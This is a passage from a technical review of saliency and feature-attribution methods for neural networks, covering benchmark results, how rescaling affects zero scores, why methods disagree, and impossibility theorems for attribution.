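Wilming and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100 data sets for each of five signal strengths. They took the absolute values of the scores and measured the AUROC, the chance that an informative pixel outranks an uninformative one, which is 0.5 for random scores. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right. There, the pattern, FIRM, PatternNet (which passes patterns instead of weights back through the layers) and PatternAttribution had AUROCs close to 1. LIME and permutation importance reached only about 0.6, and SHAP and LRP were in between. Permutation importance and LRP gave the upper right corner, which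 contains only the distractor, much higher scores than the lower left corner, which contains only the signal.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced the most successful maps, but each method's map for a single image closely matched its average map over all images and barely resembled the image itself. This is an advantage in this benchmark, because the informative pixels are the same in every image, but it would be a weakness in photographs, where the object's position varies.

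The table gives the main results of all these tests.

| Test | Irrelevant region, and in what sense | Networks | Measure | Good results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFull | disconnected cells: functionally irrelevant | seven convolutional networks | share of positive scores in the right cell (ideal 1, chance 0.25) | gradient methods, LRP, Layer-CAM: nearly 1; occlusion: high | Grad-CAM and similar methods score the twin; RISE is noisy |
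| Null patch | patch that adds nothing as a whole: functionally irrelevant as one unit | trained ImageNet network | relative score of the null patch (ideal 0, no chance level given) | Extremal Perturbation 0.05, Grad-CAM 0.14, IBA 0.21 | Grad-CAM++ 0.45, Integrated Gradients 0.53, guided backpropagation 0.70, gradient 0.84, FullGrad 1.00, DeepSHAP 1.03 |
| Shared inputs | inputs that raise all logits equally: functionally irrelevant to the probabilities | hand-built softmax classifier | Mask Error (ideal 0, no chance level given) | six methods: 0.000 | DeepLIFT in Captum: 62.9 |
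| Trigger word | other words: functionally irrelevant if training worked | fine-tuned Llama, reliable version | trigger word's share of the scores (ideal 1, chance is its share of the prompt) | feature ablation 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67 | LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14, Integrated Gradients 0.04 |
| Balanced backgrounds | background: statistically uninformative | small convolutional network and vision transformer | share of the scores on the object (ideal 1, chance is its share of the area) | three gradient-based methods on the convolutional network: 0.94–0.96 | the same methods on the transformer: 0.68–0.71 |
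| Suppressors | pixels without signal: statistically uninformative | linear classifiers | AUROC (ideal 1, chance 0.5) | pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution: nearly 1 | LIME and permutation importance: about 0.6 |

### Why the verdicts differ

Grad-CAM does badly in DiFull and well in the null patch test, while the plain gradient does the opposite. Grad-CAM fails in DiFull when the irrelevant cell shows the same class as the relevant one, because both cells activate the same feature maps and get the same weights. The null patch shows a different class and probably activates other feature maps, which have little weight for the class being explained. Grad-CAM's zeros are therefore least reliable when an irrelevant region looks like what the network has recognised.

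The gradient is zero for a disconnected cell because no path leads from the cell to the output. The pixels in the null patch do have paths to the output, and their effects cancel only when the pixels change together.

Whether the gradient or the pattern gives zero similarly depends on the example. In the suppressor example, where f = x₁ − x₂ and x₂ contains only noise, the gradient for x₂ is −1 and its pattern score is 0. Now let f = x₁, and let x₂ be an unused copy of x₁, much like the twin in DiFull. The gradient for x₂ is 0, but x₂ has the same covariance with the output as x₁, so the pattern gives both features the same score. Haufe and colleagues also list Integrated Gradients, which was nearly perfect in DiFull, among the methods that give suppressors nonzero scores.

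The measures also differ in whether they test for zero. AUROC doesn't, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A map that gives every informative pixel a score of 5 and every other pixel a score of 4 has a perfect AUROC, but a reader who expected irrelevant pixels to be near zero would badly misread it. In DiFull, the same map would get an L of 5/(5 + 3 · 4), or about 0.29.

### Do the results carry over to ordinary networks?

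Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method's performance on hand-built networks may not represent its performance in the real world. But they argue that only a hand-built network is certain to behave as intended, and that real models also contain interacting and conflicting features. Their benchmark includes trained networks for comparison.

A small error can hide a serious fault. DeepLIFT's error on the shared inputs fell from 62.9 to 0.002 when Lee and colleagues used a trained network on the same data, so the software fault would have been easy to miss there.

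The ranking of methods can also differ between hand-built and trained networks. In another test, where one feature can cancel the effect of another, Integrated Gradients had a higher mean squared error than Shapley sampling on the hand-built network (0.175 versus 0.055) but a slightly lower one on the trained network (0.060 versus 0.068). Lee and colleagues think that the hand-built network exaggerates the problem, because a conflict between features there pushes the gradients of the hidden units to zero, whereas a trained network probably spreads the conflict over many units.

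The trained networks are also an imperfect standard, because their known answers are only approximate. The network trained on the shared inputs was right 94% of the time, so it may have learned to use inputs that the correct answer marks as irrelevant.

DiFull is closer to ordinary use because it keeps the trained weights and changes only the connections between cells. Rao and colleagues concede that it might still seem artificial, so they also tested DiPart, in which each cell has its own classification head but the convolutional layers process the whole grid. Pixels near a border can therefore influence the neighbouring cell. The results were very similar, although the gradient methods localised less well towards the input, where more of the neighbouring cells can affect the output. All of these networks were convolutional, and they left vision transformers to future work.

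The null patch test uses an unmodified network but unusual inputs. Two synthetic patches on random noise are unlike any photograph in the training data, and a network may respond to them differently than it would to a real scene. Khakzar and colleagues also found it difficult to balance the parts of the optimisation, and adding more patches would make this harder.

If a method gives a nonzero score to a disconnected cell in even one network, it does not guarantee zero for functionally irrelevant regions. Success on a few networks is not enough to prove that a method has this guarantee. The gradient methods' success in DiFull extends to every differentiable network, but we know this only because we can prove that a feature with no influence has a gradient of zero. For a method without a proof, such as LRP with the z⁺-rule, rewriting the same function can be enough to turn a success into a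 failure.

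## Can maps from different methods be put on one scale?

Most software rescales a map before displaying it or comparing it with another, so an irrelevant region that a method scored as exactly zero may not appear as zero.

Some rescaling is unavoidable because different methods' scores have different ranges. RISE's scores lie between 0 and 1, SmoothGrad's are usually small numbers on either side of zero, and PolyCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that uses all the convolutional layers, can give any positive score. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) averaged the maps of seven methods, including these three, and found that PolyCAM dominated the result when the maps weren't rescaled.

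### Differences that rescaling cannot remove

Two maps may explain different outputs. In the earlier example with the logits 2x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃, the gradient of the first logit is (2, 0, 1), but the gradient of the first class's probability, P, is P(1 − P) · (2, −1, 0). The two maps have zeros in different places, so no rescaling turns one into the other. The factor P(1 − P) also falls from 0.25 at P = 0.5 to about 0.01 at P = 0.99, so the probability map shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

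This difference can arise within a single comparison. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods and describes the gradient methods as starting from the class score and the perturbation methods as measuring changes in probability.

Maps can differ in units too. Converting a gradient into a contribution in logits requires multiplying it by each pixel's value, so no single constant can convert the whole map. *SmoothGrad* accepts this multiplication when importance means a contribution to the total score. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) argues against it on the grounds that it artificially enhances the picture.

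Many methods score a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, and the user must combine the three scores into one. Suppose one pixel scores (0.5, −0.4, 0) and another scores (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Adding the scores gives 0.1 and 0.6, so the second pixel ranks higher, but adding their absolute values gives 0.9 and 0.6, so the first ranks higher. The plain sum suits measuring the whole pixel's contribution, but it is zero when the channel scores cancel.

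Maps can also differ in resolution. For several of Nishankar and colleagues' networks, Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Enlarging the grid by interpolation blends neighbouring cells, which gives some pixels in a zero-scored cell a positive score. Enlarging can also inflate totals. If a cell's score of 1 stands for one logit, copying it to every pixel produces a total of 1,024 logits unless the user also divides by 1,024. Reducing a pixel map to a coarser grid by adding up the signed scores in each block preserves the total, but scores of 5 and −5 in the same block cancel out.

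*Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) combines five maps from different depths of a network. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and takes a weighted average, which can give more weight to later layers, where the network has discarded more irrelevant information. If none of the maps has negative scores, a pixel's average is zero only if every map with a positive weight is zero at that pixel.

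### What happens to the zero

Min-max scaling replaces each score e with (e − min)/(max − min), so every map runs from 0 to 1. In the three-feature example, gradient times input changes from (3, −2, 0) to (1, 0, 0.4), and the gradient changes from (3, −1, 0) to (1, 0, 0.25). Both methods correctly gave x₃ a score of zero, but after scaling it seems to matter by different amounts in the two maps, and x₂ looks irrelevant although it lowers the output.

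The table applies the common conversions to both maps.

| Conversion | Gradient times input | Gradient | Keeps zero | Keeps sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −2, 0) | (3, −1, 0) | yes | yes |
| Absolute value | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | yes | no |
| Min-max | (1, 0, 0.4) | (1, 0, 0.25) | no | no |
| Z-score (subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation) | (1.30, −1.14, −0.16) | (1.37, −0.98, −0.39) | no | no |
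| Set negatives to 0, divide by the sum | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | yes | no |
| Divide by the sum of absolute scores (L1 norm) | (0.6, −0.4, 0) | (0.75, −0.25, 0) | yes | yes |
| Divide by the root of the sum of squares (L2 norm) | (0.83, −0.55, 0) | (0.95, −0.32, 0) | yes | yes |
| Divide by the largest absolute score | (1, −0.67, 0) | (1, −0.33, 0) | yes | yes |
| Percentile (0 for the lowest score, 100 for the highest) | (100, 0, 50) | (100, 0, 50) | no | no |

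A z-score of zero means "average for this map". Suppose an object fills a quarter of an image and scores 4 everywhere, while the background scores 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the background gets −0.58 and seems to count against the class.

With percentiles, the position of the original zero depends on how many pixels have negative scores. If 30% do, an irrelevant pixel is placed at the 30th percentile or above. Percentiles also spread a map of pure noise over the full range from 0 to 100, as they do an informative map.

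Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and then apply min-max scaling. In a pixel map, the smallest absolute score is usually close to zero, so the scaling mostly just divides by the maximum. In a coarse map, it can turn a score well above zero into zero. The Grad-CAM scores in the three-feature example, (0.67, 1.33, 3.33), become (0, 0.25, 1), which makes the first position look irrelevant. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids this by dividing by the largest absolute score instead.

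*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and divides by the sum. The paper also tried conversions that keep negative scores, but the first method worked best for predicting where people look. Predicting gaze may not require distinguishing patches that contradict the text from patches unrelated to it, since people may look at neither, but finding irrelevant regions does.

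Dividing by the plain sum is riskier, because the sum can be negative. The scores (2, −3, 0) sum to −1, so the division gives (−2, 3, 0) and reverses both signs.

A misplaced zero can also affect later calculations. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports two measures that hide the background by multiplying the image by a map scaled from 0 to 1. If min-max scaling has moved an irrelevant pixel from 0 to 0.4, the pixel keeps 40% of its value instead of disappearing.

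### Absolute values turn noise into relevance

Suppose a method's scores for a plain wall are Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The signed scores average about zero. With φ as the density of this distribution, the absolute scores average

E|Z| = 2 · ∫₀^∞ z · φ(z) dz = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

If the wall has 10,000 pixels with independent noise, its signed scores add up to zero, give or take about 100, but its absolute scores add up to about 8,000. An object of 1,000 pixels that each score 3 has a total of 3,000, so taking absolute values gives the wall about 73% of the map's total. Setting negative scores to zero instead halves the wall's total to about 4,000, which is still more than the object's.

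In a comparison between a pixel map and a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM map, the pixel map's background can look clean or noisy depending on whether the user averages it over blocks before or after taking absolute values. Averaging the signed noise first, over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, reduces its standard deviation to 1/32, and the absolute values of the block averages are only about 0.025. If the user takes absolute values first, the blocks still average 0.80.

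Some methods discard the gradient's sign while computing scores, so the user cannot restore it afterwards. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes this for its own method, ERIG, which weights contributions by squared gradients. At each step along the path, every feature's contribution has the same sign as the change in the output. If the output keeps rising, nothing cancels, and background features accumulate scores along with the object. In a signed variant, the background's contributions tend to alternate in sign and cancel. The signed variant's maps overlapped better with the object on every network tested, but plain ERIG did better on some other measures.

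Ignoring the sign can be reasonable when a test concerns only where a method places its scores. For this reason, *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) measures the share of the absolute scores that falls in a known region. But noise lowers this share. In the wall example, the object gets only 27%, although nearly all of its pixels score higher than nearly all of the wall's.

### Colour scales

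Plotting software often stretches each map to fill the whole colour range. If the highest score is 4 logits in one map and 0.004 logits in another, dividing each map by its own maximum gives both a maximum of 1, and the second map, though almost empty, looks as informative as the first.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses bananas as an example. Scaling each map separately amplifies minor scores in an image without bananas and can understate the evidence in an image full of them, so the two maps may look alike. To fix this, the paper sets the scale from the scores of a large collection of natural images.

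*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a network detects a given concept, tested a similar remedy, taking the limits of the scale from images with the concept and from random images. Min-max scaling of each image separately produced substantially more activation in images without the concept than these shared limits did.

A single extreme pixel can also spoil a map. If an object's pixels score 1 and one stray pixel scores 50, dividing by the maximum reduces the object to 0.02, which is almost black on most colour scales. With min-max scaling, a stray pixel of −50 raises the irrelevant background from 0 to 50/51, or 0.98, while the object is at 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that without clipping, outliers can make everything seem "roughly equally important".

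*SmoothGrad* found that a few pixels often have much higher gradients than the rest, and recommended capping scores at the 99th percentile. *Understanding Impacts* adopted the resulting recipe:

1. Take the absolute value of every score.
2. Add up the three colour channels.
3. Lower every score above the 99th percentile to that percentile.
4. Scale the result to run from 0 to 1.

The cap works only if the important region is not too small. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 1% is about 500 pixels. If the network relies on a road sign of 200 pixels that each score 10, and the noise elsewhere reaches at most 1, the 99th percentile is a noise score. About 300 noise pixels then appear as bright as the sign.

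The first two steps also raise the background. If the three channels contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, their absolute values add up to about 2.4 per pixel. Adding the signed channels before taking the absolute value would give about 1.4.

### The ensemble study of 2022

Mahlau and Nolde tested how the choice of conversion affects an average of seven maps, using the image classifier ResNet18 and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. In an insertion test, they added pixels to an image of random noise, highest-scoring first, and measured how quickly the probability of the class rose. In a deletion test, they replaced the highest-scoring pixels with noise and measured how quickly that probability fell.

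Min-max scaling worked best for insertion, and dividing by the L1 or L2 norm worked best for deletion. Z-scores were a close second in both, so Mahlau and Nolde recommended them as the best balance. The averaged map beat all seven individual maps on insertion, but Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and iGOS++ beat it on deletion.

These results do not show which conversion puts zero in the right place. Each conversion subtracts some constant mₖ from map k and divides by another constant sₖ, so the average of K maps is

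(1/K) · Σₖ (eₖ − mₖ)/sₖ = (1/K) · Σₖ eₖ/sₖ − constant.

The constant lowers every pixel's score equally, so it doesn't change the order of the pixels, which is all that both tests depend on. The study therefore compared different ways of weighting the seven methods. Mahlau and Nolde observed that under min-max scaling, methods that give many pixels high scores, such as Grad-CAM and RISE, contribute more to the average.

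An uncorrected offset can distort these weights. In the earlier RISE example, the relevant region scores 0.8 and the three irrelevant ones score 0.4. Dividing by the L1 norm, 2, reduces the gap between the relevant region and the others from 0.4 to 0.2. If the user first subtracts the offset of 0.4, the map is (0.4, 0, 0, 0), the norm is 0.4 and the gap after division is 1, so the same evidence has five times as much weight in the average. Min-max scaling and z-scores give the same gap with or without the offset.

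### What can be compared after each conversion?

Min-max scaling, z-scores and division by a constant all turn a score s into a · s + b, where a and b are the same for every pixel in the map. A score of zero becomes b, so it stays zero only if b = 0. Positive scores then stay positive only if a > 0. Division by a positive constant is therefore the only conversion of this form that preserves both zero and sign. A signed square root also preserves them, but it turns scores of 4 and 1 into 2 and 1, so the map no longer shows the original ratio between contributions.

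What the conversion preserved determines which comparisons remain valid. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) worked this out for models that predict where people look. The same mathematics applies to attribution maps.

- **Percentiles and ranks** preserve only the order of the scores. Two maps can still be compared by AUC or by Spearman's rank correlation, neither of which changes under any conversion that preserves the order.
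- **Min-max scaling and z-scores** also preserve the relative size of the gaps between scores, and so Pearson's correlation. For the two maps in the table, it is 0.99 before and after either conversion. It would still be 0.99 if every score in one map were 10 higher, so a high correlation does not show that two methods agree on what is irrelevant.
- **Absolute values** allow a comparison of the strength of single scores, but not of their direction. Totals over regions depend on the noise.
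- **Division by a positive constant** preserves zeros, signs and the ratios between scores. In the table, x₂ counts against the class in both maps, with two-thirds of the strength of x₁ in one and one-third in the other.

Scores from two maps can be compared directly only if the maps explain the same output in the same unit and, where the methods need a reference input, use the same one. Such maps can be plotted without conversion on one colour scale centred at zero. A gradient map and a map in logits have different units, so each must be divided by its own largest score before plotting. The same colour then means the same fraction of each map's largest score, which may correspond to very different effects on the output.

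## When two methods disagree, must one be wrong?

Two correct maps can disagree about which features matter, even when they explain the same output in the same unit with the same reference input. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), Integrated Gradients gives one feature all the credit and Shapley values split it equally, and both results follow from the methods' definitions. Other disagreements come from bugs or too few samples, and then at least one map is wrong.

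### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted two maps as disagreeing if they had different top features (21 people), opposite signs (19) or a different order among the top features (18). All but one thought score values could not be compared directly across methods.

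Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. In the table's example, two methods each give positive scores to the same five features. One ranks them A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, C, D, E, A.

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
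| Sign agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.6 |

Only one feature has moved, yet the measures range from no agreement to perfect agreement.

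The study covered six methods: gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. One network used COMPAS, a data set with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top-five features that two methods have in common, was higher. But with only seven features, two random top-five lists would share 71% of their features on average.

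Disagreement was stronger on news texts, which averaged about 44 words. For the top 11 words, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had one of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the parts being scored matters. But LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related methods, which could explain their high correlation instead.

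On the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed well with either method in the second. This held even for logistic regression, a model too simple to explain the disagreement.

In a second study, 25 people compared maps for COMPAS predictions. When the maps disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the times it was an option and gradient times input 7%. They often justified the choice by the method's theory or publication date, or because the map matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a metric. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

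### Newer measurements

The choice of method can also change a conclusion about which network is best. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much their attribution maps changed during fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after. Their main measure was the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after fine-tuning, as a share of the regions' combined area. They also computed the correlation between the two maps' scores.

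| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When the networks are ranked by overlap, the first two swap places between methods and ResNet50V2 comes last under both, although Elangovan and Ting describe the rankings as reversed. When they are ranked by correlation, ResNet50V2 comes first under both methods, so the choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of method. Overlap also favours large regions. Two random regions that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, compared with about 0.25 for regions that each cover 40%.

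*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) keeps the method (SHAP) fixed and varies the model, the reverse of what Krishna and colleagues did. The study made 93,510 comparisons on 24 data sets. Among models that predicted the same class, the rank correlation of the scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. These disagreements are between models. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in the data, and that one model predicts "yes" when x₁ is positive and another when x₂ is positive. The two models always make the same predictions, but their maps should differ because they use different features.

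### One product, several correct answers

Let f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6, with a reference of zeros.

| Method | Scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | How fast does the output change when one feature changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input | (6, 6) | How far would the output fall if this rate held until the feature reached 0? |
| Occlusion | (6, 6) | How far does the output fall if one feature becomes 0 and the other stays? |
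| Integrated Gradients | (3, 3) | How much does each feature contribute as both grow from 0 together? |
| Shapley values | (3, 3) | How much does each feature add, on average over both orders? |

Each method's score is correct. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, which matches the gradient, and setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 6, which matches the occlusion score. An error arises only when someone uses one method's score as a measure of what another method computes. A reader who took the Integrated Gradients score of 3 as the effect of deleting x₁ would expect the output to fall to 3, but it would fall to 0.

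Ancona and colleagues explain why occlusion gives x₁ a score of 6 and Integrated Gradients gives it 3. Both methods multiply a feature's value by an average gradient, but occlusion moves only that feature from 0 to its value. Since x₂ stays at 3, the derivative with respect to x₁ is always 3, and the score is 2 · 3 = 6. In Integrated Gradients, x₂ grows along with x₁, so the derivative rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, which gives 2 · 1.5 = 3.

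Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this idea to eight methods. Each fits a linear function to the model, but over a different set of inputs. Gradients and SmoothGrad use inputs close to the one being explained. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients use scaled-down copies of it. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP use copies with some features switched off. This grouping matches the pairs that agreed in Krishna and colleagues' experiments. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT do not fit the framework.

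Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the largest error that the best linear function makes anywhere in the input space. However well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. For the product, the gradient at (2, 3) gives the approximation 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3). At (2.1, 3.1) this is 6.5, close to the true value of 6.51, but at (0, 0) it is −6 instead of 0. For a linear model d is 0, so the theorem sets no positive lower bound on the error.

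### When methods must agree

Some methods give identical scores under known conditions, so a disagreement under those conditions indicates an error. The table leaves out the tiny effect of the constant ε in LRP's ε-rule and uses an all-zero reference for methods that need one.

| Methods | Condition for equal scores |
|---|---|
| ε-rule LRP and gradient times input | the only nonlinear units are ReLUs |
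| ε-rule LRP and DeepLIFT | no bias terms, and every nonlinear function gives 0 at 0 |
| Integrated Gradients and gradient times input | ReLU network without bias terms |
| SmoothGrad and gradient | the noise shrinks to zero |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a version of LIME with Gaussian noise) | enough samples |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ε-rule LRP, DeepLIFT and one-feature occlusion | linear model |

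The first row follows from a reformulation by Ancona and colleagues. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each nonlinear unit by the derivative f′(z), where z is the unit's input. The ε-rule is equivalent to using f(z)/z instead and multiplying the result by the network's input. For a ReLU, both quantities are 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01, the derivative is 0.25 but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to give meaningful maps for sigmoid networks.

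Sarpong and Commey state the first equivalence only for ReLU networks without bias terms, but it also holds with them. For example, ReLU(x + 1) outputs 3 at x = 2, and gradient times input gives x a score of 2. Under the ε-rule, x contributes 2 of the 3 units, so it receives 2/3 of the total relevance of 3, which is also 2. The bias absorbs the remaining 1.

DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, but Ancona and colleagues found that it breaks down when a network multiplies units together, as some recurrent networks do. Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which outputs 3 at (2, 3). Integrated Gradients gives (2.25, 0.75), which sums to 3, but DeepLIFT's rule gives (3, 3), which sums to 6. DeepLIFT fails by its own standard here, because its inventors designed it to be complete.

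Agreement between methods doesn't prove that a map is right, either. For positive inputs, a ReLU network without bias terms can compute min(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 3), gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ε-rule LRP and DeepLIFT must all give (1, 0). Yet setting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0, so it would be a mistake to treat the four matching maps as independent evidence that x₂ is irrelevant.

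### What the impossibility theorem says

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a feature's score shows how the output would change if the feature changed. For a model f with one feature x, any complete method must give x = 2 the score f(2) − f(0) when the reference is 0, whatever f does near 2.

- Model A is f(x) = x, so the score is 2.
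- Model B rises steadily from 0 to 2.5 as x goes from 0 to 1.5, then falls by 1 for each unit of x. Its output at 2 is also 2, so the score is 2.

A small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B, but a user who sees only the score cannot tell which model produced it. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that always outputs 0 gets this score, and so does a model whose output falls to −0.5 at x = 1.5 and then rises back through 0 at x = 2.

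The theorem makes this general. Fix an input, a feature, a range of values around the feature's current value, and two different ways, g₀ and g₁, in which the output could depend on the feature within that range. A user sees only the attribution scores and applies any rule, possibly a random one, to decide between g₀ and g₁. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of choosing g₀ among all models that follow g₀. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of choosing g₁ among all models that follow g₁. If the attribution method is complete and linear, then

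specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½, so it already reaches this limit. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The theorem assumes that the reference inputs sometimes have values of the feature outside the chosen range. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that follow g₀ or g₁ within the range and consist of two joined linear pieces elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks include such functions if g₀ and g₁ are piecewise linear.

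Bilodeau and colleagues use models that depend on only one feature for the proof. Completeness and linearity then force the method to assign this feature the whole difference between the output and the average reference output. By bending the function outside the range, as in model B, they can set that difference to any value without changing the behaviour inside the range.

This is a worst-case result. No rule based on the scores works for every model in the class, but a rule could still work well for many trained networks. The result also does not imply that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey draw that conclusion from it. Every complete and linear method with the same reference gives the models in the proof the same score. Integrated Gradients and SHAP would therefore agree perfectly on models A and B, and neither would show which way the output moves.

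The plain gradient does distinguish models A and B, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can tell sensitive from insensitive features without error if the changes to the feature are small enough. The guarantee does not extend to larger changes, such as deleting the feature.

### From the theorem to trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem is not confined to specially constructed models. They consider f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is a standard normal random number, and conclude that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. With n = 2 and reference inputs whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6, the slope is positive when a exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only when a exceeds 2.5. The signs therefore differ about 30% of the time. (The printed result omits the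 condition that the references have a mean of 0. With a mean of 0.7, the signs would differ only about 8% of the time.)

They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and, in a second test, whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

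Part of the poor result on the first test probably comes from how the researchers used the scores. They predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if its score was above a threshold. In the linear model f(x) = 3x with a reference of 0, Integrated Gradients gives −6 at x = −2, although raising x raises the output. Dividing the score by the difference between x and the reference would recover the correct slope of 3. The tables had features centred on zero, so many values lay below a reference of zeros. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, so that no value lay below it. The image tests are also narrow because they changed only single pixels, and in the main results by at most 10% of their range.

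*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that a single explanation gives no tangible information about a complex model unless one can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. Models A and B show that limiting a model's steepness is not enough for complete and linear methods, since neither has a slope above 1.67. Scores at neighbouring inputs do help. At x = 2.1, model A scores 2.1 and model B scores 1.9, so this second score distinguishes the two models when the first could not.

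A user can also skip the scores and test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues test whether the output depends on a group of features by sampling random changes to those features and checking whether any of them changes the output. For ten pixels and a model of limited steepness, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant group over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

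### Error, information or a reason to report more?

Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as a problem to solve, because people may otherwise rely on a misleading map for a serious decision. They call for better metrics, or for new methods that avoid conflict by sharing principles. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes the network, adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective so that developers can control how much disagreement remains.

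Such training can make a network easier to explain, but the map the methods agree on may still be wrong. A network could meet the objective by becoming closer to linear, which would be a real simplification. It could also come to resemble the min example, where four methods give the same misleading zero. The maps also explain the newly trained network, so they do not settle a disagreement about the old one.

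Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view, that the question of which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed because the methods rest on different assumptions. The product example supports them, but the DeepLIFT example shows that the question sometimes has an answer.

Others use disagreement as information. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that shows two SHAP methods, LIME, and the decision rules of a random forest side by side. When these conflict for some range of a feature's values, an expert can compare that range with what is known about the subject. Three specialists found the display useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions, although the one without a background in explanation methods found it harder to connect the rules to the scores. Users judge agreement by eye, and a study of three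 people is too small to show whether the display improves decisions.

Elangovan and Ting recommend that researchers either test a claim about stable explanations with several methods or limit the claim to the method they used. They argue that one well-chosen method is not enough, because there are no agreed criteria for choosing it. But a specific question can be the criterion. If a radiologist wants to know whether the model's diagnosis changes when one region is hidden, occlusion tests exactly that, and a conflicting Grad-CAM++ map is no reason to doubt the result. Reporting several maps is more useful if researchers state which question each one is meant to answer.

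### How to investigate a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for separating a difference in definition from a fault in the calculation:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the same logit, and score the same parts, such as pixels or regions.
2. Compare the value functions and reference inputs.
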